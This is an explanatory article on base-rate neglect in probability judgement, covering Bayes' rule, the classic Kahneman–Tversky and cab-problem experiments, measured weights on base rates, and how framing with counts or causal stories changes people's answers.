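# Base-rate neglect: why success stories outweigh the record of failed ventures

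## Base rates, case evidence and Bayes' rule

Base-rate neglect, also called the base-rate fallacy, is the error of giving too little weight to how common an outcome is when one has information about a particular case. Clinical psychologists knew of it by 1955, when Meehl and Rosen warned that people who design and use diagnostic tests pay too little attention to how rare a condition is (recounted in Bar-Hillel, 1977, *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*). Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) made the error a central topic in the psychology of judgement. Economists took an interest later, since starting a business or buying a share depends on estimating probabilities.

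Suppose someone reads a magazine profile of a young founder and wants to judge how likely her company is to succeed. She left a famous university without a degree and has written software since she was twelve, and the writer compares her with the founders of well-known companies. The profile is almost entirely about her, and its writer has no reason to mention the founders who also left university early and wrote software as children, but closed their companies after two years.

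A sound estimate of a venture's chance of success requires two kinds of information, the base rate and case evidence. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in the group a case comes from, which here is the share of new companies that succeed. Case evidence is information about the particular person, venture or stock being judged, such as a founder's history and resemblance to famous people. The group of past cases that supplies the base rate is called the reference class. It might be all new companies, or only software companies with outside investors, and people can reasonably disagree about which to use.

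Popular stories about resemblance to famous founders are poor evidence. The start-up investor Paul Graham once told a newspaper that anyone who looked like Mark Zuckerberg could trick him, and the remark became a minor internet meme. Graham (2014) explained in *I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg* that he was joking about one applicant, whose company fell apart almost immediately.

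### Combining the two

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a base rate with case evidence. It is easiest to use in odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 to win, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

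posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the case evidence is among successes than among failures. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help tell them apart. The posterior is the probability of success given both the base rate and the case evidence, and the posterior odds are that probability written as odds.

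Bayes' rule follows from counting. In an invented population of 10,000 ventures, 100 succeed. Half of the successes have some trait, such as a founder who fits the magazine profile, and so do 5% of the failures (495 of 9,900).

| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fails | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The first column shows 545 ventures with the trait, of which 50 succeed, so a venture known only to have the trait has about a 9% chance of success. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of success are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

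A person who leaves out the base rate has only the likelihood ratio. Reading that ratio as the odds of success gives 10 to 1, or about 91%. That answer is ten times too high, even though every fact used to reach it is true.

The trait is good evidence, raising the venture's chance of success from 1% to 9%, and this is part of why the mistake is tempting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the fallacy to confusing how much a new fact adds to the case for a conclusion with how strong the whole case then is. In the invented population, the trait adds a lot, but the venture is still likely to fail. Failures outnumber successes so heavily that the trait, though rare among failures, appears in 495 of them. An even chance of success would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, so a trait that half the successes share would have to appear in only 50 of the 9,900 failures.

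### Two probabilities that are easy to swap

The table also shows that 50% of successful ventures have the trait, while 9% of ventures with the trait succeed. Both percentages describe the same 50 ventures, first as a share of the 100 successes and then as a share of the 545 ventures with the trait. An investor needs to know how often founders who left university early succeed, but a profile writer who notices that half of all great founders left early has learned only the first percentage.

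A conditional probability can differ greatly from its inverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57% of the people who died in the United States in 2000 were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of people in that age group died that year.

Mistaking one of these probabilities for the other is called the inverse fallacy. It is a different error from base-rate neglect, though the two can produce similar wrong answers. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, separates them with a well-known problem about breast-cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The correct probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 7.8%. Ignoring the base rate gives 89%, and the inverse fallacy gives 80%. Most physicians given the problem answered between 70% and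 80%, which fits the inverse fallacy somewhat better than base-rate neglect.

In some problems, different errors produce the same wrong answer, so the answer doesn't show which error a person made. In the cab problem, which Bar-Hillel works through, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time reports that a Green cab caused an accident. The prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of about 41%. A person who ignores the base rate answers 80%, and so does a person who confuses the chance of a "Green" report, given a Green cab, with the chance of a Green cab, given the report.

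In the venture example, Bayes' rule gives 9%, the inverse fallacy gives 50% and ignoring the base rate gives 91%. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, asked 45 people to judge the probabilities of a hypothesis and its opposite, given the same evidence. They found that the inverse probabilities predicted how people's answers departed from Bayes' rule. At least some apparent base-rate neglect may therefore be the inverse fallacy.

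### How much neglect

So far the base rate has been either used or dropped. People can also do something in between, and a small change to Bayes' rule makes room for that. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a survey of the field, uses a form that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

judged odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ

The exponents c and d are the weights a person gives to the case evidence and the base rate, respectively. Bayes' rule requires both to equal 1. Base-rate neglect means that d is below 1. Neglect is complete when d is 0 and partial when d is between 0 and 1. Most of the experimental evidence points to partial neglect.

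Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so complete neglect amounts to prior odds of 1 to 1. The person behaves as if success and failure were equally common. Partial neglect moves the base rate some of the way towards 50%. Here is the venture example again, with the case evidence given its proper weight (c = 1) and different values of d:

| Weight d | Base rate the person in effect uses | Judged chance of success |
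|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 80% |
| 0 (complete neglect) | 50% | 91% |

A person with a d of 0.6 gives the base rate considerable weight but still overstates the venture's chances fourfold. At a d of about 0.5, they judge the venture as likely to succeed as to fail. When an outcome is rare, partly neglecting the base rate is therefore enough to cause most of the error.

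The other exponent, c, matters too, because people also tend to draw too little from evidence. Benjamin gives an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, another holds the reverse, and someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. The chance that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people's intuitive answer is 70% or 80%. Both urns are equally likely at the start, so d has no effect and the whole error comes from c. In the venture example, the two mistakes push the answer in opposite directions. A person who sets both c and d at 0.6 answers 20%, which is closer to the truth than the 39% of someone who weighs the evidence correctly and neglects only the base rate. So a judgement can be nearly right even when it gives the base rate much too little weight.

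Neglect can also build up as facts arrive one by one. A person's judgement after the first fact becomes the starting point for the next, and someone with a low d discounts it again. Benjamin describes a model in which this happens with every new piece of information, even a useless one. Suppose the reader with a d of 0.6, who now puts the founder's chances at 39%, learns the founder's favourite colour. The colour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing, but under the model the estimate rises to 43% because the reader discounts the base rate again.

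### When the base rate is high

Because neglect pulls the base rate towards 50%, it makes rare outcomes seem more likely and common ones less likely. Suppose 95% of a hypothetical group of borrowers repay, and a warning sign is twice as common among those who default. The prior odds of repayment are 19 to 1. The sign halves them, so a borrower with the sign still repays about 90% of the time. A lender who ignored the base rate would see odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of repayment, and would be too pessimistic and turn away good customers.

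Kahneman and Tversky found that neglecting base rates made estimates too high in one group and too low in another. They described a man called Dick in terms designed to give no clue to whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. They told some participants that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that it came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance that Dick was an engineer, which was 20 points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second.

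When the base rate is high, evidence for an outcome can make people less confident of it. Benjamin cites a 1992 study by Griffin and Tversky in which participants started with a 90% probability that one of two hypotheses was true, then saw a sample that mildly supported it, with six of ten results in its favour. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should have risen to about 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Participants gave too little weight to the starting probability, which lowered their confidence more than the weak evidence raised it.

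Sample-size neglect and the conjunction fallacy are related errors, but neither involves the weight given to prior odds. Sample-size neglect is trusting a pattern in a handful of cases about as much as the same pattern in thousands. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination more probable than one of its parts, such as thinking a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

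### A low chance and a bad bet

A founder with a 9% chance of success will probably fail, but can still be worth backing if success pays enough. An investor who loses the whole stake in every failure breaks even on average when a success returns about 11 times the stake. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made the same point in a letter to shareholders, which Fox Business quoted in *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Makes Failing a Key Part of Winning*. He wrote that one should take a bet with a 10% chance of a 100-times payoff every time, though "you're still going to be wrong nine times out of ten".

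Base-rate neglect does harm when it leads people to pay too much for an investment. Suppose a venture returns three times the stake if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An investor who puts its chance of success at 39% expects an average profit of about 16%. If the true chance is 9%, the investment loses about 72% on average. If the payoff were 50 times the stake, investing would be the right decision at either probability, so the decision would not reveal the misjudgement.

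A gamble with a high average payoff may not suit everyone. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, found that founders with venture-capital backing received an average of $5.8 million in cash when their companies went public or were sold. Almost three-quarters of them received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. An investor can spread money across many such companies and come close to the average, but a founder usually has only one. Hall and Woodward calculated that, for a founder with a moderate dislike of risk, the prospect at launch was worth only slightly more than a safe salaried job.

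## The experiments that found base rates underweighted

### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote a short sketch of a graduate student named Tom W. He was highly intelligent but lacked true creativity. He liked order and tidy systems, his writing was dull apart from corny puns and flashes of sci-fi imagination, and he had little sympathy for other people.

One group of 69 people never saw the sketch. They estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States studied each of nine fields, and their averages served as the base rates. Another 65 people read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. The people who made the actual prediction were 114 graduate students in psychology. They read the sketch, learned that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school from the results of projective tests (in which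 people respond to ambiguous images), and ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying each one now. The average answers for five of the fields were:

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank (1 = most similar) | Likelihood rank (1 = most likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
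| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, the likelihood ranks nearly matched the similarity ranks, with a correlation of .97, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between likelihood and base rate was −.65, so participants tended to think Tom was less likely to be in fields with more students. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a field with about three times as many students.

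That choice could still be right if the sketch fitted computer science students more than three times as often as students of humanities or education, because the evidence would then outweigh the base rate. But the psychology students had little confidence in this kind of evidence. When Kahneman and Tversky asked them how often a prediction from projective tests would name the right field, their median estimate was 23%, compared with 53% for predictions from high-school students' own accounts of their interests and plans.

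A follow-up experiment varied how much people trusted the sketches. Participants read descriptions of five graduate students as they had been in ninth grade. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that people like the participants made correct predictions from such sketches about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. When evidence is less reliable, predictions should move closer to the base rates. Participants in the 27% group were less confident that their first choice was right (56%, against 70% in the other group), but their rankings followed the base rates about as weakly, with an average correlation of .16, against .13 in the other group.

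Participants also ranked the fields for Don, knowing only that he had taken part in the same study and was now a first-year graduate student. For Don, the correlation between likelihood and base rate was .74. People therefore had a fair idea of which fields were large, and they used it when they had no description.

### Engineers and lawyers

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of the Tom W. sketch, so nobody can calculate the correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem by giving two groups the same descriptions but different base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the numbers were reversed. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four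 who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel.

Let R be the likelihood ratio of Jack's description in favour of an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds that Jack is an engineer should be:

with 70 engineers: R × 70/30

with 30 engineers: R × 30/70

Dividing the first line by the second removes R and leaves 49/9, or about 5.44. The odds given by people who heard of 70 engineers should therefore be 5.44 times the odds given by people who heard of 30, however strongly people think the description suggests an engineer. If people who heard of 30 gave Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, or odds of 1 to 1, people who heard of 70 should have given him about an 84% chance.

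Across the five descriptions, the mean judgement was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.2. The difference was too large to put down to chance, so the base rate had some effect. If one person had given both averages as answers, that person's d, the weight on the base rate in the formula given earlier, would be about 0.12.

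Kahneman and Tversky then asked about a man chosen at random from the 100, with no description. The median answers were 30% in one group and 70% in the other, exactly matching the base rates. For Dick, whose description gave no clue to his profession, the same people had ignored the base rates and answered 50% in both groups.

The result for Dick is less secure than the result for Jack. Benjamin found some later experiments with uninformative descriptions that repeated it, and four in which people answered with the base rate. For informative descriptions like Jack's, researchers have found neglect many times, though often milder than in 1973. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes one close match, a 1990 experiment by Krosnick, Li and Lehman. When participants learned the base rate before reading about Jack, as in the original, their mean answer was 53% whether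 engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group.

Chan and Feldman have designed a new replication of the 1973 problems. According to Peer Community in Registered Reports' *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited* (2024), their plan received acceptance in principle after three rounds of review, meaning that reviewers approved the design before seeing any results.

### The cab problem

In both of these experiments, people had to judge for themselves how strongly a description favoured one profession. In the cab problem, a witness reports a Green cab in a mostly Blue city. People are told the share of cabs of each colour and how often the witness is right, so they do not have to estimate the strength of the evidence.

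The probability that the cab was Green is only 41%, even though the witness is right 80% of the time, because there are so many Blue cabs to mistake for Green ones. Suppose the witness sees 100 cabs, 85 of them Blue and 15 Green. The witness correctly calls 12 of the Green cabs Green, but also calls 17 of the Blue cabs Green. Of these 29 reports of "Green", 12 are correct, which is about 41%.

In Bar-Hillel's study, 80% was both the median answer and the most common one, given by 36% of participants. Only about 10% of participants came near the correct answer of 41%. Her participants were mostly applicants to the Hebrew University who were given these problems during their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. Benjamin and colleagues note that roughly 5% made the opposite mistake of ignoring the witness and answered close to 15%.

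The result has held up well. Researchers have found the same pattern when only 1% of the cabs were Green, which makes the correct answer about 4%. In 2009 Dohmen and colleagues found widespread base-rate neglect on a problem of this type in a representative sample of 988 Germans.

As the previous section explained, an answer of 80% could also come from the inverse fallacy. Another of Bar-Hillel's problems helps to separate that error from base-rate neglect. Participants read that among adults aged 25 to 35, the percentage of suicides was three times larger among single people than among married people, and that 80% of the age group was married. They then estimated how many of 100 suicides in the group were single people. The prior odds are 20 to 80 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so the correct answer is 43. About two in five of the 37 participants answered 75, which is the answer the ratio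 alone gives, and only six answered between 30 and 50. The inverse fallacy does not explain the answer of 75, because the problem states no conditional probability that a person could have reversed. Misreading might explain some of these answers, since a hurried reader could think that single people accounted for three times as many suicides.

### Measuring the weight on the base rate

Economists and psychologists have measured base-rate neglect more precisely with urns, poker chips and biased coins. These experiments give people a base rate and evidence of known strength, so researchers can calculate the correct answer and how much each number affected people's judgements.

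To do this, they take logarithms of both sides of Grether's formula, which turns the multiplication into addition:

log(judged odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

A researcher collects judgements from many problems with different base rates and evidence, then uses regression to find the values of c and d that fit them best. The estimate of d is a slope that measures how much people's log odds change when the log prior odds change by one unit and the evidence stays the same.

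Some problems isolate one of the weights. When the two possibilities are equally common, as in Edwards's urn example, any error must come from how people use the evidence, and when the evidence is neutral, it must come from how they use the base rate.

Griffin and Tversky's 1992 experiment with coins included both kinds of problem. They told participants that a coin spun on a table can be biased, and that this one landed heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Participants learned how common the heads-biased coin was (the base rate), saw the result of ten spins, and judged the probability that this coin was the heads-biased one. The median answers for three of the base rates, which Benjamin and colleagues reprint, are below with the correct answers.

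| Heads in ten spins | Base rate 10%: correct | Median | Base rate 50%: correct | Median | Base rate 90%: correct | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | 20% | 45% | 69% | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 7 | 36% | 60% | 84% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| 8 | 56% | 80% | 92% | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| 9 | 74% | 85% | 96% | 90% | 99.6% | 99% |

The columns for a 10% base rate most resemble judging an unlikely venture, and every median answer in them is too high. With seven heads, for example, the median answer was 60%, while the correct answer is 36%.

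These numbers are enough to estimate d by hand. At a base rate of 50%, people who saw seven heads answered 70%, so they treated seven heads as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.33. At a base rate of 10%, people who saw seven heads answered 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 2.33 gives 0.64, the prior odds they in effect used. Those odds correspond to a base rate of 39% instead of 10%, and to a d of 0.20. Benjamin and colleagues did this calculation for all 20 conditions in which the base rate was not 50%, and got values from 0 to 1.02, with all but one between 0 and 1. They warn against taking any single value too seriously, because the method treats median answers from many people as if one person had given them.

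Benjamin's meta-analysis combines many experiments of this type. Where people saw all the evidence at once, the estimate of d was 0.60, with a standard error of 0.07. In the experiments that paid people for accuracy, it was 0.43. A person with a d of 0.60 treats a base rate of 10% as if it were about 21%, and with a d of 0.43, as if it were about 28%. Paying people evidently does not eliminate the error, but it may not make it worse either, since the paid experiments also differed from the others in other ways.

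When people received evidence in stages and answered after each stage, the average d across eight papers was 0.88, which would turn a 10% base rate into about 13%. The "base rate" at each stage of these experiments is mostly the person's own previous answer, which people may be more reluctant to discount. Benjamin also notes that in several such experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer when they received new evidence. Keeping the same answer gives the previous one full weight, so these participants would push the average d towards 1.

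The staged experiments also have a statistical problem. People's previous answers contain some random error, and when a regression uses those answers as a predictor, the error tends to pull their slope towards zero, which could look like neglect. Two of the papers used a method that corrects for this and got similar results.

### What an average weight can hide

All of these averages suggest partial neglect, but an average can show partial neglect even when hardly any individual does. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave people the same problem in two forms. Some read about a ball drawn from one of two urns, and others read about a cab and a witness. Both versions had a base rate of 25%, evidence that was 80% accurate and a correct answer of 57%. Participants earned a bonus if their answer was within five percentage points of the correct one.

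With urns, hardly anyone answered near the mean of 52%, although that mean was close to correct. Answers clustered at 25% (the base rate), 80% (the accuracy of the evidence), and 50%. With cabs, far more people answered about 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When Bordalo and colleagues gave the same people both versions, much of the change came from those who answered with the base rate for the urns and the witness's accuracy for the cabs.

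If half of a group always answered with the base rate and the other half always answered with the accuracy of the evidence, a regression on the whole group would give a c and a d of 0.5 each, as if everyone had weighted both numbers by half, even though nobody had combined them. Benjamin's 0.60 could partly be such an average. It summarises reasonably well how far off a group's judgements will be, but it is a poor guide to how any one person reasons. The shift in d from urn problems to cab problems also means that d is not a fixed personal trait.

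A more recent experiment on how stories shape beliefs, *Fooling Yourself* (2026), also found that the weight on people's earlier beliefs was significantly below 1 in every version of the task. Participants overreacted to informative clues, whereas in most urn experiments people underreact to evidence.

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues for a second weight in addition to the one on the base rate, because people can also neglect how common the evidence is. Nearly all successful founders own a laptop, but so does nearly everyone else. A person who counts how often laptops and success occur together, but forgets to divide by the number of laptop owners, will think laptops predict success. Shavit shows that experiments in which people choose between two outcomes given the same evidence cannot detect this mistake, because the frequency of the evidence cancels out. Ratings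 could detect it, and Shavit proposes an experiment that would use them to estimate both weights. Nobody has yet tested whether the two weights vary separately.

### Why recent evidence counts for more

If people discount their earlier belief each time they learn something, the order of the evidence matters. For example, someone with prior odds P might see two pieces of evidence, with likelihood ratios L₁ and then L₂, and read each correctly (c = 1).

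odds after the first piece: L₁ × Pᵈ

odds after the second piece: L₂ × L₁ᵈ × P^(d²)

The newest piece of evidence has full weight, the one before it has weight d, and the original base rate has weight d². If d is 0.6, those weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, and another piece of evidence would reduce the base rate's weight to about 0.22.

Suppose a venture has an even chance of success, and an investor hears one piece of good news with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one piece of bad news with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The two cancel out, so the investor should end at 50% whichever comes first. An investor with a d of 0.6 ends at 39% if the bad news comes last and at 61% if the good news comes last.

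This investor can never become certain, because old evidence counts for less as new evidence arrives. Even an endless run of good news of the same strength would not raise the estimate above 94%, and one piece of bad news would then lower it sharply. Given the same good news, a person who followed Bayes' rule would approach certainty.

Several experiments have found that the latest evidence affects people's final answers more than evidence from the middle of a sequence. Others have found that the earliest evidence also has more effect than the middle. Base-rate neglect does not explain the stronger effect of early evidence, which Benjamin attributes to people interpreting new evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. He knows of no experiment designed to measure both effects together, so it is hard to say which is usually stronger.

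Benjamin describes a direct test that Troutman and Shanteau ran in 1977. Participants saw two beads drawn from one of two boxes. The beads favored one box, and participants gave it an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked them to update, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty sample came first, people stayed at 50%, so they understood that it contained no information. Being asked to update was apparently enough to make them discount what they had already learned.

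### When good news lowers confidence

Base-rate neglect can also make people less sure of something after seeing evidence for it, as when six heads in ten spins lowered a 90% belief to 70%. Benjamin and colleagues call this the moderation effect.

Under the formula, a person who reads the evidence correctly becomes less confident whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1 but below P^(1 − d), where P is the prior odds. At a base rate of 90%, P is 9, so with a d of 0.6, favourable evidence lowers the person's confidence if its likelihood ratio is below about 2.4.

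In Griffin and Tversky's experiment, the effect appeared even with evidence above the 2.4 threshold. Seven heads in ten spins has a likelihood ratio of about 5, yet with a base rate of 90% the median answer was only 85%. It took eight heads for people's answers to rise above the base rate. Their threshold was higher than 2.4 because they gave too little weight to the coin spins as well as to the base rate.

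Benjamin and colleagues point out a similar case in Bar-Hillel's data. Participants learned that eight of ten urns held mostly blue beads, and that three of four beads drawn from a random urn were blue. The draw therefore raised the chance that the urn was mostly blue from 80% to 97%. The most common answer was 75%, though only 14 of 54 people gave it. Evidence for the moderation effect is limited because few experiments pair a base rate with evidence that points in the same direction.

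In ordinary life, the base rate and the new evidence agree most of the time. Suppose 5% of people have a disease and a test gives the right result for 90% of both sick and healthy people. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 32%, but a person who completely ignores the base rate says 90%. This is the familiar version of the error. But 86% of results are negative. After a negative result, the chance of disease is below 1%, but the same person says 10%, double the base rate. Base-rate neglect therefore makes people overreact to surprising results and leaves them too uncertain after the much more common unsurprising ones.

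### Two other errors that can look like neglect

People also infer too little from evidence, as Edwards's example showed. Psychologists call this conservatism. In Benjamin's meta-analysis, when people saw all the evidence at once and both possibilities were equally common, they gave it an average weight of 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid for accuracy. A researcher who assumes that people use evidence correctly can therefore badly misestimate d.

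In Griffin and Tversky's experiment, people who were given a base rate of 33% and saw seven heads gave a median answer of 57%, when the correct answer was 72%. If they had weighted the coin spins correctly, an answer that low would mean they gave the base rate almost twice the weight it deserved (d = 1.93). But they underweighted the spins, and correcting for this lowers d to 0.82, which means they underweighted the base rate too. Underweighting the evidence, known as conservatism, can therefore hide base-rate neglect when the base rate and the evidence disagree, as they do in the cab problem.

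When the base rate and the spins point to the same coin, conservatism exaggerates the neglect. With a base rate of 67% and seven heads, the median answer was 71%, while the correct answer was 91%. If we assume that people read the spins correctly, d is −1.05, as if they thought the heads-biased coin was less likely because it was more common. Correcting for conservatism gives a d of 0.07.

Problems with neutral evidence avoid the difficulty. Five heads in ten spins favours neither coin, so people can't underreact to it, yet their median answer was 60% when the base rate was 90%. The comparison between engineers and lawyers also avoids the difficulty, because both groups of participants read the same descriptions. If they underreacted to them equally, the underreaction cancels, just as R does.

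Extreme-belief aversion, a reluctance to hold or state beliefs close to 0% or 100%, can also be mistaken for base-rate neglect. In experiments that DuCharme published in 1970, people's answers were about right when the correct answer was between roughly 27% and 73%, but not extreme enough outside that range. When a very high or very low base rate calls for an answer near 0% or 100%, someone with this aversion will give a more moderate one and seem to be neglecting the base rate.

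This explanation fails for the cab problem, where the correct answer is 41% and people chose the more extreme 80%. It also has trouble with people who correctly answered 30% and 70% when they had no description. The best test uses problems with the same correct answer and different base rates. If people only disliked extreme answers, they would give the same answer to all of them. Four of Griffin and Tversky's conditions come close to this:

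| Base rate | Heads in ten spins | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 67% | 7 | 91% | 71% |
| 50% | 8 | 92% | 80% |
| 33% | 9 | 93% | 90% |

The correct answers are within three points of each other, but the median answers differ by 30. People were nearly right when the coin spins were the main reason to favor heads, and far too low when the base rate was. Conservatism alone would produce the opposite pattern, with the largest errors where the answer depended most on the spins.

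Some of the measured neglect may come from extreme-belief aversion, a dislike of giving extreme answers. Benjamin's estimate of 0.60 for the weight on the base rate adjusts for conservatism but not separately for this aversion, so the true weight in those experiments could be somewhat higher.

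## When people use base rates, and when leaving them out is no mistake

The weight people give a base rate depends a good deal on how they come across it. Several experimenters have changed a problem's wording or procedure without changing its arithmetic, and got quite different answers.

### A base rate with a cause behind it

Tversky and Kahneman (1982) tested a second version of the cab problem, in which the two companies have equally many cabs but one company's cabs account for 85% of the accidents. The witness is as reliable as before and names the company with fewer accidents, so the correct answer is still 41%. The median answer fell from 80% to 60%. Someone who accepted the witness's stated reliability and answered 60% would have a d (the weight on the base rate) of about 0.57, compared with zero for someone who answered 80%.

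A likely reason is that the number of cabs on the road doesn't affect how anyone drives, whereas a company with most of the accidents probably has careless drivers, which feels like a fact about the cab in question. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, mention a refinement by Locksley and Stangor, who held that people use a causal base rate only when it adds to the causes they already know from the case itself. They also mention a rival idea, that people neglect base rates because such figures are pallid and abstract next to a vivid description.

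A bare failure rate for new companies is a lot like the count of Blue cabs. People might take it more seriously if they also heard why the companies failed, for instance that most ran out of money before they had enough customers.

### Drawing the description oneself

The share of engineers among the 100 men matters for judging Jack only if someone drew his description at random from the 100. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that this had happened, though they had made the descriptions up. Gigerenzer and his colleagues thought that a brief assurance might not be enough to make people treat the description as a random draw.

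They gave 48 students the original questionnaire, with real descriptions of four engineers and lawyers added to those of Jack and Dick. Another 49 students drew the descriptions themselves. The experimenter showed each of them ten sheets of paper, three or seven marked E for engineer and the rest L for lawyer, then folded the sheets and shook them in an urn. The student drew one, and the experimenter unfolded it so that only the description was visible. The experimenter deceived these students too, since all ten sheets in an urn carried the same description, so that everyone judged the same six men. Nobody could notice because each urn was used for a single draw.

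The table compares people who heard that 70% were engineers with people who heard 30%. The "gap" is the difference between their average answers.

| | Students told about random drawing | Students who drew the sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, six descriptions | 9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Further gap needed to match Bayes' rule | 18.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Share of the needed gap that people produced | 35% | 63% |
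| Gap for Dick, the uninformative description | 1.2 points | 17.8 points |

Seeing the draw nearly doubled the effect of the base rate, but people still fell more than a third short of Bayes' rule.

Judging by these results, the d of 0.12 calculated earlier from the averages in the 1973 experiment is probably a little low. The same calculation gives 0.23 for the students who were told about the drawing and 0.41 for those who did it, but these figures understate the effect of the base rate, because individual answers varied widely and averaging them hides some of that effect. Even a group that followed Bayes' rule exactly would have scored only about 0.7 by this method.

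Even the questionnaire group's gap of 9.8 points was about twice the original one. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their real descriptions, which were less stereotyped than the invented ones. If a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the man is an engineer in the group with 70 engineers and a 43% chance in the group with 30, a gap of 37 points. If the description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the chances are 99% and 93%. When a description distinguishes the two professions this well, the base rate barely changes the correct answer, so a small gap doesn't show that people neglected it.

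The students also explained how they had reached their answers. The most common method in both groups (about 41%) was to compare the description with their picture of an engineer and a lawyer, and to consider the base rate only if that didn't settle the matter. In the questionnaire group, 26% said they used resemblance alone, compared with 14% of those who drew the sheets.

This habit of turning to the base rate last may explain why experimenters have had mixed results with Dick. A person who has just read several informative descriptions may keep looking for clues in one that has none. When Ginosar and Trope showed people only one description, and it was uninformative, base rates had a large effect on their judgement. Similarly, in the Constance data, the base rate mattered more when Dick came first. However, only four people in each condition saw him first, so the pattern could have been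 chance.

Familiarity may matter too, since football fans revise their expectations about games every week. In a second experiment, students estimated the chance that a German football team had won a game, given its half-time score and the number of games it won that season, which was 7, 10, 15 or 19 out of 34. If a half-time lead is twice as common in games a team wins as in games it doesn't, a team that won 10 games has a 45% chance of winning when ahead, and a team that won 19 has a 72% chance. Someone who ignored the base rate would give both teams the same chance. Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that the students' judgements were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule. They did not specify how much more common a half-time lead actually is in games a team wins, so the result is stronger evidence that the students used the season's record properly than that they judged the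 lead correctly.

### Counts instead of percentages

Most people get the breast-cancer problem wrong when its numbers are percentages. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage rewrote it with counts. Of every 1,000 women screened, 10 have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The question is how many of the women who test positive have cancer, and the answer is 8 out of 103, the same 7.8% as before. *Base-rate respect*, a 2007 review by Barbey and Sloman, reports that 16% of participants answered correctly with percentages and 46% with counts. Among 48 physicians, the figures were 10% and 46%.

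The improvement was larger on another medical problem. In this problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it is falsely positive for 5% of healthy people. When researchers asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease, almost half said 95%. Only 18% gave the expected answer of about 2%. Cosmides and Tooby then tested Stanford undergraduates, and Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, reports that 12% were right on the original problem and 76% (72% according to Barbey and Sloman) on a version with counts. When students first marked the sick people and the positive tests on a page of 100 squares, 23 of 25 were right.

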